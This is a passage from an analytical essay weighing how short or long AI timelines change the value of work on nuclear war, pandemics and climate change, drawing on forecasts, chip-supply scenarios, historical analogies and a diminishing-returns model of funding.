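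Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the success rate by as much as three-quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling the evidence, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models.

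The trial surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. After forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, though most of those who answered again left their estimate unchanged or raised it.

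The trial weakens the case for a risk of 1.5 percent a year. The experts who gave that figure took a test score as evidence of what AI would let people do, but the score was a poor guide to what AI let beginners do in 2025. The forecasters still disagreed widely, though. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter at 1 percent or more.

The trial is also a poor guide to the next ten years. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a real attacker might have training, helpers or more than eight weeks. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a new trial found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent. They did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7 percent of people using AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and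 11 percent in a 2030 trial. Hong and colleagues note that leading AI companies and governments regard AI-assisted biological attacks as one of the most important emerging risks to study.

### Which dangers come early enough

If AI arrives in ten years instead of 40, work on a danger that AI would end keeps its full importance only if the annual risk during those ten years is at least four times as high as it would otherwise have been. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes would not rise at all, and most of the harm that emissions cuts could prevent would come after AI arrives. The fivefold increase in epidemic risk in the 2025 survey would be large enough. The smaller increase in the later survey, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, would leave biosecurity work with a little under 60 percent of its importance. Even that estimate is generous, because slower AI progress would also raise the risk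 eventually, and the higher risk might then last longer.

Short timelines affect the risk of nuclear war differently depending on its cause. The risk of war from a false alarm or an ordinary crisis is roughly the same each year, so short timelines make preventing such a war about three-quarters less important. The risk of a war over AI itself comes with the transition, and short timelines either leave it unchanged or increase it by giving governments less time to prepare. The share of the total risk from each cause is guesswork, because none of the surveys included a question about it.

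A risk can still be large after losing most of its importance. The median expert puts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe over ten years at 2.5 percent, which implies at least 250,000 expected deaths. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.5 percent implies at least 50,000. Ord's estimate for asteroids implies about 800 expected deaths over the same period, even assuming that each existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

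## What a nuclear war or pandemic would do to the AI transition

Most nuclear wars and pandemics, even ones that killed billions of people, would leave survivors who could later build advanced AI. For a longtermist, the value of preventing such a catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether the survivors would handle AI better or worse than people would have without it. The quantity *d* in the illustrative formula stands for this.

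In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt says he thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to help humanity by stopping it before it builds something worse. The war would set the world economy back a long way, but most people and technology would probably survive. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, so they would have more reason to rush to build powerful AI and would take less care.

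One reader replied that survivors might instead fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. Cotton-Barratt found that plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less plausible after a nuclear war. He thought it somewhat more likely that survivors would create a world government to prevent a repeat.

### Lost chips, power and trade

A war could delay AI by destroying a handful of factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*). Some of its factories are abroad, but about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The US government wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, a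 goal Taiwan calls impossible. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government will try to keep the best technology at home.

Chipmakers can absorb a lot of disruption if nobody attacks their factories. The war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026, blocking about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories need for cooling. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. But in April, Epoch AI judged in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that many more months of closure probably would not interrupt the production of AI chips. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was less than 3 percent of its revenue, so it could pay far more for power.

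*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's chip production. In one, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months; in the other, world microprocessor output falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate holds only if those other companies and their suppliers are still working, which they might not be after a nuclear war between great powers. Such a war could also destroy the data centres that hold existing chips and the power stations that supply them. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expected even a war without a nuclear exchange to cause long delays in both the United States and China, because of cyberattacks, ruined power grids and the end of trade between them.

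A pandemic would leave the factories standing but could keep their workers away. Covid did not do this for long enough to matter. TSMC's revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020, and OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that May. After chips ran short, the United States passed a law in 2022 that set aside about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. But Covid killed only about one person in 500 in its first two years, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of 15 million deaths. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be fifty times as deadly, so Covid is a poor guide to whether engineers would still come to work.

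The two catastrophes could also happen together. Shulman (2020) points out in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* that countries fighting an all-out nuclear war would also be much more likely to release biological weapons, and that the Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for such a war.

### Who would lead afterwards

Shulman, who later wrote the cost-benefit study with Thornley, thinks today's nuclear arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction and worries more about who would be left in charge after a war. In the comments on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, the post with the very low extinction estimate, he described a war with Russia that wrecks the NATO economies and their chip supplies. China would then dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, which he thought would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely.

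Forethought's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the two researchers who made them, estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. He put it at 50 percent if China gains a decisive advantage from AI, and at 10 to 20 percent if the United States does. Using 15 percent for the United States, a war that shifted the advantage to China would cut the chance of avoiding this outcome from 85 percent to 50 percent, a loss of about two-fifths. If a nuclear war had a one in four chance of causing that shift, this effect alone would reduce the chance of a good future by about a tenth.

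By the same numbers, a war that crippled China and spared the United States would look beneficial, so whether a war would help or harm depends on who fights and who is hit. A war that ruined both might leave the lead to a country that is far behind today. Even a war over Taiwan has no obvious winner in AI. The United States would lose most of its chip supply but keep TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China also buys chips that depend on Taiwan, and it would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate after an invasion. It might gain more from a peace deal in which the United States relaxed its chip export controls.

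A war could make the transition more dangerous by shrinking the leading developer's lead, even if no rival overtook it. A developer with a year's lead can stop for six months to fix a model it does not trust, but one whose rival has caught up would fall behind by stopping. A commenter on the world-war scenario feared that the loss of Taiwan would leave China and the United States with about the same computing power, so that neither would have a lead that gave it time for safety work.

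The person who made the low extinction estimate was unconvinced by Shulman, because the United States might attack China rather than let it become the leading power, and because hardly anyone had studied how much it matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship develops AI first. This person would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to a permanent AI regime this century were below 1 in 100 million. That figure is hard to defend, because if a full-scale nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of happening this century, fewer than one such war in 5 million would lead to a permanent AI regime. The lack of research is a reason to doubt any precise figure, including one that low.

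### Fear and rivalry

Sarah Weiler argues in *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) that even one nuclear weapon used in war could make the AI transition more dangerous, because countries might trust each other less, cooperate less and race harder for new technology, including AI. But she thinks nobody can say how likely this is. The shock might strengthen the taboo on nuclear weapons or break it. This uncertainty supports her view that governments should try to prevent any nuclear use, since the damage could be enormous. It also makes the effect on AI a weak basis for comparing grants.

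Past wars and crises give some support to both sides. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues carried on. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it tested its own bomb. Cotton-Barratt expects a similar pattern, in which a secret project outlasts the fear that started it and rivals cannot agree on controls afterwards.

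On the other side, the use of poison gas in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using chemical and biological weapons but not making them. Germany developed nerve gas in the following decade. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that ended most nuclear tests above ground. A commenter on Weiler's essay added that Mikhail Gorbachev had named research on nuclear winter as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal, and suggested that such research might explain a cut of about 20 percent in warheads before the Cold War ended. Weiler saw no good reason to credit the research with a cut that large.

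The missile crisis is the most encouraging of these cases, but both governments survived it intact and could see that they shared a danger. A nuclear war would make survivors careful about AI only if they blamed the technology more than each other. They might if an AI warning system had started the war by mistake. If one side had lost because its AI was worse, its survivors would draw the opposite lesson. Survivors who did want to be careful would also need some way to check that their former enemies were being careful too.

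Leaders who recognised AI's importance during a war would be especially unlikely to slow its development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, assassinations, and secret government projects with little room for safety research. It adds that the two sides might sabotage each other enough to delay AGI by a long time.

### Democracy, cooperation and emergency powers

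Forethought's researchers think a catastrophe that killed billions could leave survivors less democratic, less open to new moral ideas and less willing to cooperate. Shulman makes the related point that some good features of modern liberal democracy arose by chance and might not recur. The role of chance is a reason to expect a worse outcome only if today's world is better than what history usually produces. If today's world is about average, starting again would be as likely to improve matters as to harm them. After the Second World War, for example, the western Allies helped West Germany and Japan become democracies, while the Soviet Union set up dictatorships across eastern Europe.

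Covid is the best recent evidence of how a global disaster affects cooperation, and it is mixed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let laboratories elsewhere start on vaccines at once. But rich countries bought most of the early doses, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the rules for sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines for later. By then the United States had given notice that it would leave the organisation.

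Trust in experts fell as well. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in late 2023, and had recovered only slightly a year later. A distrustful public would make it harder for a government to slow AI on the advice of scientists.

Covid also made some people more afraid of technology, as Cotton-Barratt's critic would predict. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments on viruses. Three months later, the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of vaccine work using mRNA, the technology behind two of the most successful Covid vaccines. Fear led to restrictions on protective research as well as dangerous research. Survivors who feared AI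 might likewise close the companies that publish their safety tests while leaving military laboratories alone.

A nuclear war or pandemic could lead governments to take emergency powers, and some might keep them after the crisis. Most democracies gave up their emergency powers as Covid receded. In Hungary, parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree without a time limit in March 2020. It ended that arrangement within three months, but the government continued to claim special powers on other grounds, citing the war in Ukraine from 2022. A government with such powers during the AI transition could take control of the country's AI companies. That might end a reckless race between them, or it might give transformative AI to a leader whom no court could overrule.

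Safety research would be easy to lose because so few people do it. Many of them live around San Francisco and London, which a nuclear war might destroy. Their published papers would probably survive somewhere, but a country short of food and electricity would have little money to train replacements.

### Whether delay would help

If a catastrophe delayed AI by ten years, researchers might use the time to make it safer. Forethought's two researchers also estimated, for each of their three AI dates, how good the future would be if AI did not take over. On their scale, 1 is a future close to the best possible.

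| AI research fully automated by the end of | MacAskill's estimate | The other researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

Both thought eight more years would help, mainly because a slower transition would make an extreme concentration of power less likely. They also thought another ten years would undo the gain, mainly because authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. They warned that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

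These estimates assume a peaceful delay in which science and philosophy advance, governments get used to AI, and funding for safety research grows. A nuclear war could postpone AI from 2027 to 2035 without any of this happening.

People who want to delay superintelligence usually have a plan for the extra time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wants to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do so by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher describe would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophe. Both plans need countries to work together, which a war would make harder even as it slowed AI by force.

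McAleese guesses that a year of delay removes one percentage point of AI risk. Suppose this is right, and a war delays AI by ten years but leaves behind hostility that adds five points of risk. If safety research continues at its full pace, the delay removes ten points and the transition becomes safer overall. If research runs at 30 percent of that pace, the delay removes only three points and the transition becomes more dangerous. The two effects balance if research runs at half its normal pace.

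Even that assumes AI development stops. If researchers kept improving their methods on the chips they still had, AI could leap ahead once new chip factories opened, as Cotton-Barratt fears it might after a temporary pause. So a catastrophe would give us useful time only if it held back AI more than it held back safety research, and if the survivors did not start a new race as soon as they could. Someone who thinks all this is likely still has no reason to welcome a war, because governments can slow AI without killing anybody. But they should give less weight to the long-term benefits of preventing one.

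### MacAskill's 3 percent

MacAskill guesses that catastrophes other than AI takeover reduce the future's expected value by about 3 percent. He attributes half of this loss to extinction and half to "rerun risk and trajectory change". Rerun risk is the danger that a catastrophe destroys the first AI systems and the knowledge of how to control them, so people have to go through the AI transition again. Trajectory change means that survivors build a worse future than people would have built without the catastrophe.

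Suppose each transition has a 20 percent chance of going badly, and a successful one has a 5 percent chance of being followed by a catastrophe that forces humanity to repeat it. The possible repeat then adds 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.8 percentage points, to the risk. Putz, a commenter who is more optimistic about rebuilding, thinks the second attempt might be easier to govern, since everyone would know that an earlier civilization had reached something like AGI. A nuclear war before the first transition carries no rerun risk, because the survivors would still face the transition only once. The relevant effect of wars in the next few years is therefore trajectory change.

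On MacAskill's split, catastrophes that people survive reduce the future's expected value by 1.5 percent. If such a catastrophe has a 15 percent chance of happening in the next century, it would destroy a tenth of the future's value on average, and if the chance is 5 percent, it would destroy 30 percent. Preventing one in a hundred of these catastrophes would be worth 0.015 percent of the future's value, the same as preventing one in a hundred extinctions. A longtermist who thinks survivors would manage AI just as well would conclude that preventing these catastrophes adds nothing to the value of the far future.

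The split also affects which projects look best. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst pandemic could prevent extinction, but it would do little about the other half of the loss, because the world outside would still have collapsed. The arms-control specialist's hotline mostly prevents wars that humanity would survive, so nearly all its long-term value depends on trajectory change. Storing food for neutral countries could save many more lives than either project, but according to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, it would probably have little effect on the far future, because the poorest countries have little influence over AI.

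That author also doubts that the best projects for protecting people from nuclear war would be the best for protecting the AI transition. Anyone worried about a permanent dictatorship could work on that directly, and most routes to one probably involve no nuclear war. Shulman largely agrees about priorities. He thinks a nuclear war could do great harm through its effect on AI, but he had favoured spending less than 1 percent as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin, because he considered the dangers from AI larger, more likely in the near term, more neglected and easier to reduce.

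## Futures in which AI neither ends nor solves the other risks

The calculation that short timelines make nuclear work less important leaves out any war after transformative AI arrives. Some leaders of AI companies do expect roughly that sharp a break. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people may soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that the resulting process would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

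AI could become very powerful while countries keep their nuclear missiles and power stations keep burning coal. It might spread slowly through institutions, or several rival countries might have advanced AI and keep their arsenals. A treaty, an accident or public opposition might also halt its development. All of these futures raise both *s* and *M* in the illustrative formula.

### AI that spreads slowly

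The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be both normal and important. They mean that people and organisations will stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They call this the median outcome, give no probabilities, and do not try to predict what comes afterwards.

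Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Models become more capable, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They took 40 years to learn that electric power can go wherever the work is, and to rearrange their buildings, training and hiring around that.

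Nuclear forces would probably adapt to AI more slowly than most organisations. Narayanan argues that today's AI agents can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high-stakes work, but not all three at once, and few jobs have higher stakes than nuclear command. A speaker in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, similarly said that armies and governments will face a lot of friction in adopting even the best model. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is sensible, but a frightened leader could still misread a crisis. If the risk of a nuclear catastrophe stayed at 0.25 percent a year, the nuclear experts' median estimate, the total risk over another 40 years would be 9.5 percent.

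AI might raise the risk of pandemics before lowering it, because defenders have to go through institutions that attackers can ignore. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. AI could speed up the design of the next vaccine without much shortening the months of trials and review that follow. Somebody making a virus needs no clinical trial, though they still need materials and laboratory skill.

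In this future, cutting emissions would keep most of the value it would have without transformative AI. Farms and coastal cities in the 2060s would be much like today's, and warming would still damage them. AI might help engineers invent a better battery or reactor, but somebody would still have to finance it, get permits and connect it to the grid. Humanity would stay exposed to all three hazards for perhaps 20 to 40 years after AI becomes capable enough to remove them.

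### The evidence from 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In November 2026 they and a colleague announced a new research organisation, STABL, to study what limits AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of those effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. But they also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 essay had rejected very fast takeoff scenarios. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and that even then no event in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

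Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want much more effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when the models' safeguards fail. That is a reason to do more of some traditional biosecurity work, such as screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air.

AI's abilities have grown fast, as METR's time horizons show, but this does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never predicted slow progress in the laboratory. When the disappointing release of GPT-5 won their essay new admirers, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. An impressive product should not change it much either, because the test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is what happens once people try to use the models.

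Unreliability is one thing that slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The usual tests don't distinguish between two ways an agent might reach 70 percent accuracy. It might succeed every time on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work.

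Employment has changed less than many people predicted. Narayanan points out that about ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to nearly disappear within five years, but there are now more of them. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. In software, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. Even if AI did that third instantly, a project would finish only one and a half times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it.

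This evidence has gaps. Narayanan found that companies blaming AI for layoffs were already under financial pressure, but a company can also shrink by not hiring, which a list of layoffs would not show. The software calculation assumes that AI will not learn to do the other two-thirds of the job. The number of radiologists is weak evidence about nuclear or biological danger. An air force could use AI to look for a rival's mobile missiles long before hospitals in the same country reorganise their work, and an attacker with a laptop does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology. Slow economic change is therefore stronger evidence against AI soon removing these hazards than against AI soon increasing them.

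The evidence on whether AI can automate research is mixed. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research projects, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them, but METR's experience asking models to design evaluations suggests that the gap may not last. So far, 2026 looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would, with fast progress in AI and slow progress in using it, but it would probably look the same if a sharp break were two or three years away.

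### A late break can still be sharp

Someone can doubt that AI will transform civilization soon and still expect it to do so later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil gives it about a 20 percent chance. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and both think civilization needs a plan for its transformation.

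An abrupt AI transition in 2040 would affect work on other risks differently from a slow one that is half finished by then. Suppose a hotline would open in 2031, and a programme to cut emissions would do most of its good after 2050. If AI suddenly ends the dangers they address in 2040, the hotline has nine useful years and the emissions programme has almost none. If AI spreads slowly, both can do most of what their planners hoped. A climate funder therefore needs to know how sudden the change will be as well as when it will come, and the timing is already uncertain.

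Critics of the comparison with electricity say that earlier technologies left the thinking to people. Factory owners, for example, had to learn by trial and error how to rearrange their factories around electric motors. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the debate depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a human can, and sees no reason why it could not, for example, manage other AIs. If it can, AI could do much of the reorganising that took factory owners 40 years. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical and that its reliability lags behind its ability, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

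*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* says that Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and argues that a technology capable of that is hardly normal. Part of Narayanan's answer is that governments should prevent AI from owning companies and hiring and firing people, because that would already be a disaster for democracy, even if the AI meant well.

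The critics are right that some of the 40 years was thinking time, which AI could shorten. But owners also had to wait for old machinery to wear out and for workers and lawmakers to accept new arrangements. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), arguing that even AGI does not offer the prospect of a bureaucracy without people. Nuclear disarmament depends mostly on consent, so even if an AI system quickly drafted an excellent treaty, the Senate could still refuse to ratify it.

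### Several powers with AI and arsenals

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. If he is right, one country may soon be able to dictate terms to the rest. Narayanan strongly disagrees, arguing that the economic rewards depend on how well a country uses AI, not on who reaches a given level of ability first. In that case, several countries could have advanced AI for a long time without any of them dominating.

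Nuclear-armed states would have little reason to give up their weapons in these futures, and perhaps more reason to keep them, as insurance against a rival's AI. The risk of nuclear catastrophe therefore has no obvious end. The United States has lived with a nuclear-armed rival since 1949. If that risk were 0.25 percent a year, it would come to about 18 percent over another 80 years, not counting any danger from AI.

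In 1951, Bertrand Russell forecast that the future would bring extinction, barbarism or world government. He left out the possibility that several hostile governments would continue to coexist with nuclear weapons, which is what happened. The Rethink Priorities team cites his forecast as a warning to people who expect AI to change everything.

People who began building nuclear institutions in the 1950s had decades in which their work could matter, although someone who believed Russell would have seen little point in such slow work. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. We cannot conclude from the failed forecast that Russell overestimated the danger, since the world may simply have been lucky. If it was, the danger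 remains, which is a reason not to neglect nuclear work.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to halt dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium |
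| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High |

These are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, but they show that different futures call for different work. In the sabotage scenario, AI develops slowly because each country fears that a rival will attack its project. For this to last, projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to monitor and damage the projects. Barnett and Scher are unsure how stable that would be. Preventing nuclear war would be especially valuable in this scenario, because sabotage could escalate.

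Pandemic risk would depend more on who had access to the models. If governments kept them secret, fewer individuals could misuse them, although rival states might hide weapons research and be slower to share news of outbreaks. Barnett and Scher expect defence to fall behind if companies release the models freely, because they think biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

Climate change would remain a problem of cooperation. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with its rivals, and better advice from AI would not change that. AI could make clean energy so cheap that countries would choose it anyway. But countries racing to build data centres for AI could also burn whatever fuel they can get fastest.

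### A halt or a cap

A worldwide halt to AI development would prolong exposure to other risks more predictably than anything else. Barnett and Scher think scientists might need decades of research before development could safely resume. If transformative AI would otherwise have arrived in five years, a 30-year halt means 35 years of exposure to nuclear war instead of five. A donor who supports such a halt and expects it to succeed cannot also cite imminent AI as a reason to give up on nuclear work.

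The danger in those years depends on how the halt comes about. A treaty would require the United States and China to cooperate and verify each other's compliance, which might also make war less likely. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that Americans should stop antagonising China if they think they will need such a treaty. An accident or a public revolt against AI could stop companies in some countries and leave their rivals free to continue. US regulators, for example, approved no new nuclear reactors between the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and 2012, partly because of public fear and partly because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. France, and later China, went on building reactors, and the American pause did nothing to reduce nuclear arsenals.

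A halt to AI development would stop AI from giving attackers new abilities, but it would not erase models that people had already downloaded, and biotechnology would continue to get cheaper. Pandemic risk might therefore still rise, though more slowly. Defenders would gain time for projects that short timelines would rule out, such as fitting germicidal lamps in most public buildings. A long halt would look much like the century that climate scientists already model, so emissions cuts would keep nearly all their value. If governments capped AI permanently at a safe level, people would remain exposed to every hazard for as long as they would have been without AI.

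### Work that outlasts a transition

Even if transformative AI does cause a sharp break with the past, the effects of some earlier work may last through it. In 2021 the researcher Michael Aird questioned an assumption that some effective altruists seemed to be making, that present work is valuable only for its effects before transformative AI arrives or its influence on the transition. He argued that countries, religions and political systems lasted through the Industrial Revolution, and that people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it had good effects after it. In his view, they could probably have predicted those effects, which did not come from changing how industrialisation went.

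The history of slavery partly supports this. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, long before the first steam-powered mills, but the organised British campaign began only in 1787, when industrialisation was under way. For a time, industry made the problem much worse, which made the early campaigners' cause more important. Cotton mills needed raw cotton, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

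Other campaigns are less encouraging. In the 1640s the Levellers in England demanded the vote for far more men, but most working men didn't get it for over two centuries. We also tend to remember the campaigns that won. The Industrial Revolution took generations, so parents could pass their principles on to their children, whereas an AI transition might take a few years. Aird only tentatively rejected the idea of a complete break, and accepted that early campaigners would have gained a lot from knowing when and where industry was coming, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

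For the arms-control specialist, that would mean working first with the governments that lead in AI and caring more about the agreement than the equipment. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 began as a pair of teleprinter links. The two governments later added satellites, then fax machines, then email, and the arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union. A new hotline could also outlast its original technology, as long as people still decided whether to go to war.

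## Neglected problems and diminishing returns

Even a hotline that could outlast the AI transition has to compete with AI work for funding. The illustrative formula leaves out what a project costs, which depends partly on how much others already spend, because they will usually have funded the best projects first.

### How a smaller problem can deserve the next dollar

Suppose nobody knows how hard a problem is, and solving it is equally likely to take $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and costs $9 million. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion adds the same 25 points but costs $900 million, so each extra dollar adds, on average, a hundredth as much to the chance of success.

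If the possible costs are spread smoothly over this range, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the resources, which means that every doubling adds the same amount. The good done by one more dollar is then proportional to

importance of the problem ÷ resources already devoted to it

Suppose a large risk has an importance of 10 and receives $300 million, while a small one has an importance of 1 and receives $10 million. The next dollar is worth 10 ÷ 300, or about 0.033, on the large risk and 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, on the small one. It does three times as much good on the small risk because that risk is a tenth as important but gets only a thirtieth of the money.

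That advantage shrinks as money moves to the smaller risk. The best split of the $310 million is proportional to importance, with about $282 million for the large risk and $28 million for the small one. A donor with another $1 billion should give about $890 million of it to the large risk. Neglect is therefore a much stronger reason to give a field the next grant than to give it most of the money.

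### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used logarithmic returns to compare two kinds of AI safety work. One prepares for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years, and the other for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little more work on either is proportional to

probability of facing the problem × relevance of present work ÷ total resources

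The total work on a problem includes the work people will do before they need the solution, not just what they have done so far. If AI comes late, more people will have had longer to work on it, probably in a richer world, so one more year of work today makes less difference. Present work is also likely to be less relevant to late AI, because it is harder to guess what AI will look like in 50 years than in ten.

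Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Eight people discussed the question about probability before answering it, and five answered each of the other questions without discussion.

| Ratio | Range of answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI ÷ probability of late AI | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work to early AI ÷ relevance to late AI | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
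| Total resources for late AI ÷ total for early AI | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work on late AI ÷ past work on early AI | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, although the researchers thought late AI was between four and five times as likely.

The order reverses in a second model, where work attracts more work, as when a good paper brings in students who later teach others. If both fields grow exponentially, adding 1 percent to all the work done so far keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1 percent adds the same chance of success however large the field has become, so the time left no longer matters. The value of present work is then the probability divided by the amount of past work. The ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so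 work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that people were probably doing too little to prepare for early AI. Few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. But the inputs were uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 when everyone's lowest answers are combined and about 150 when the highest are. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic.

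The first model can compare any two risks if it includes an extra term for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. This term usually matters little. If one problem's possible difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, the term changes the comparison by at most a factor of two.

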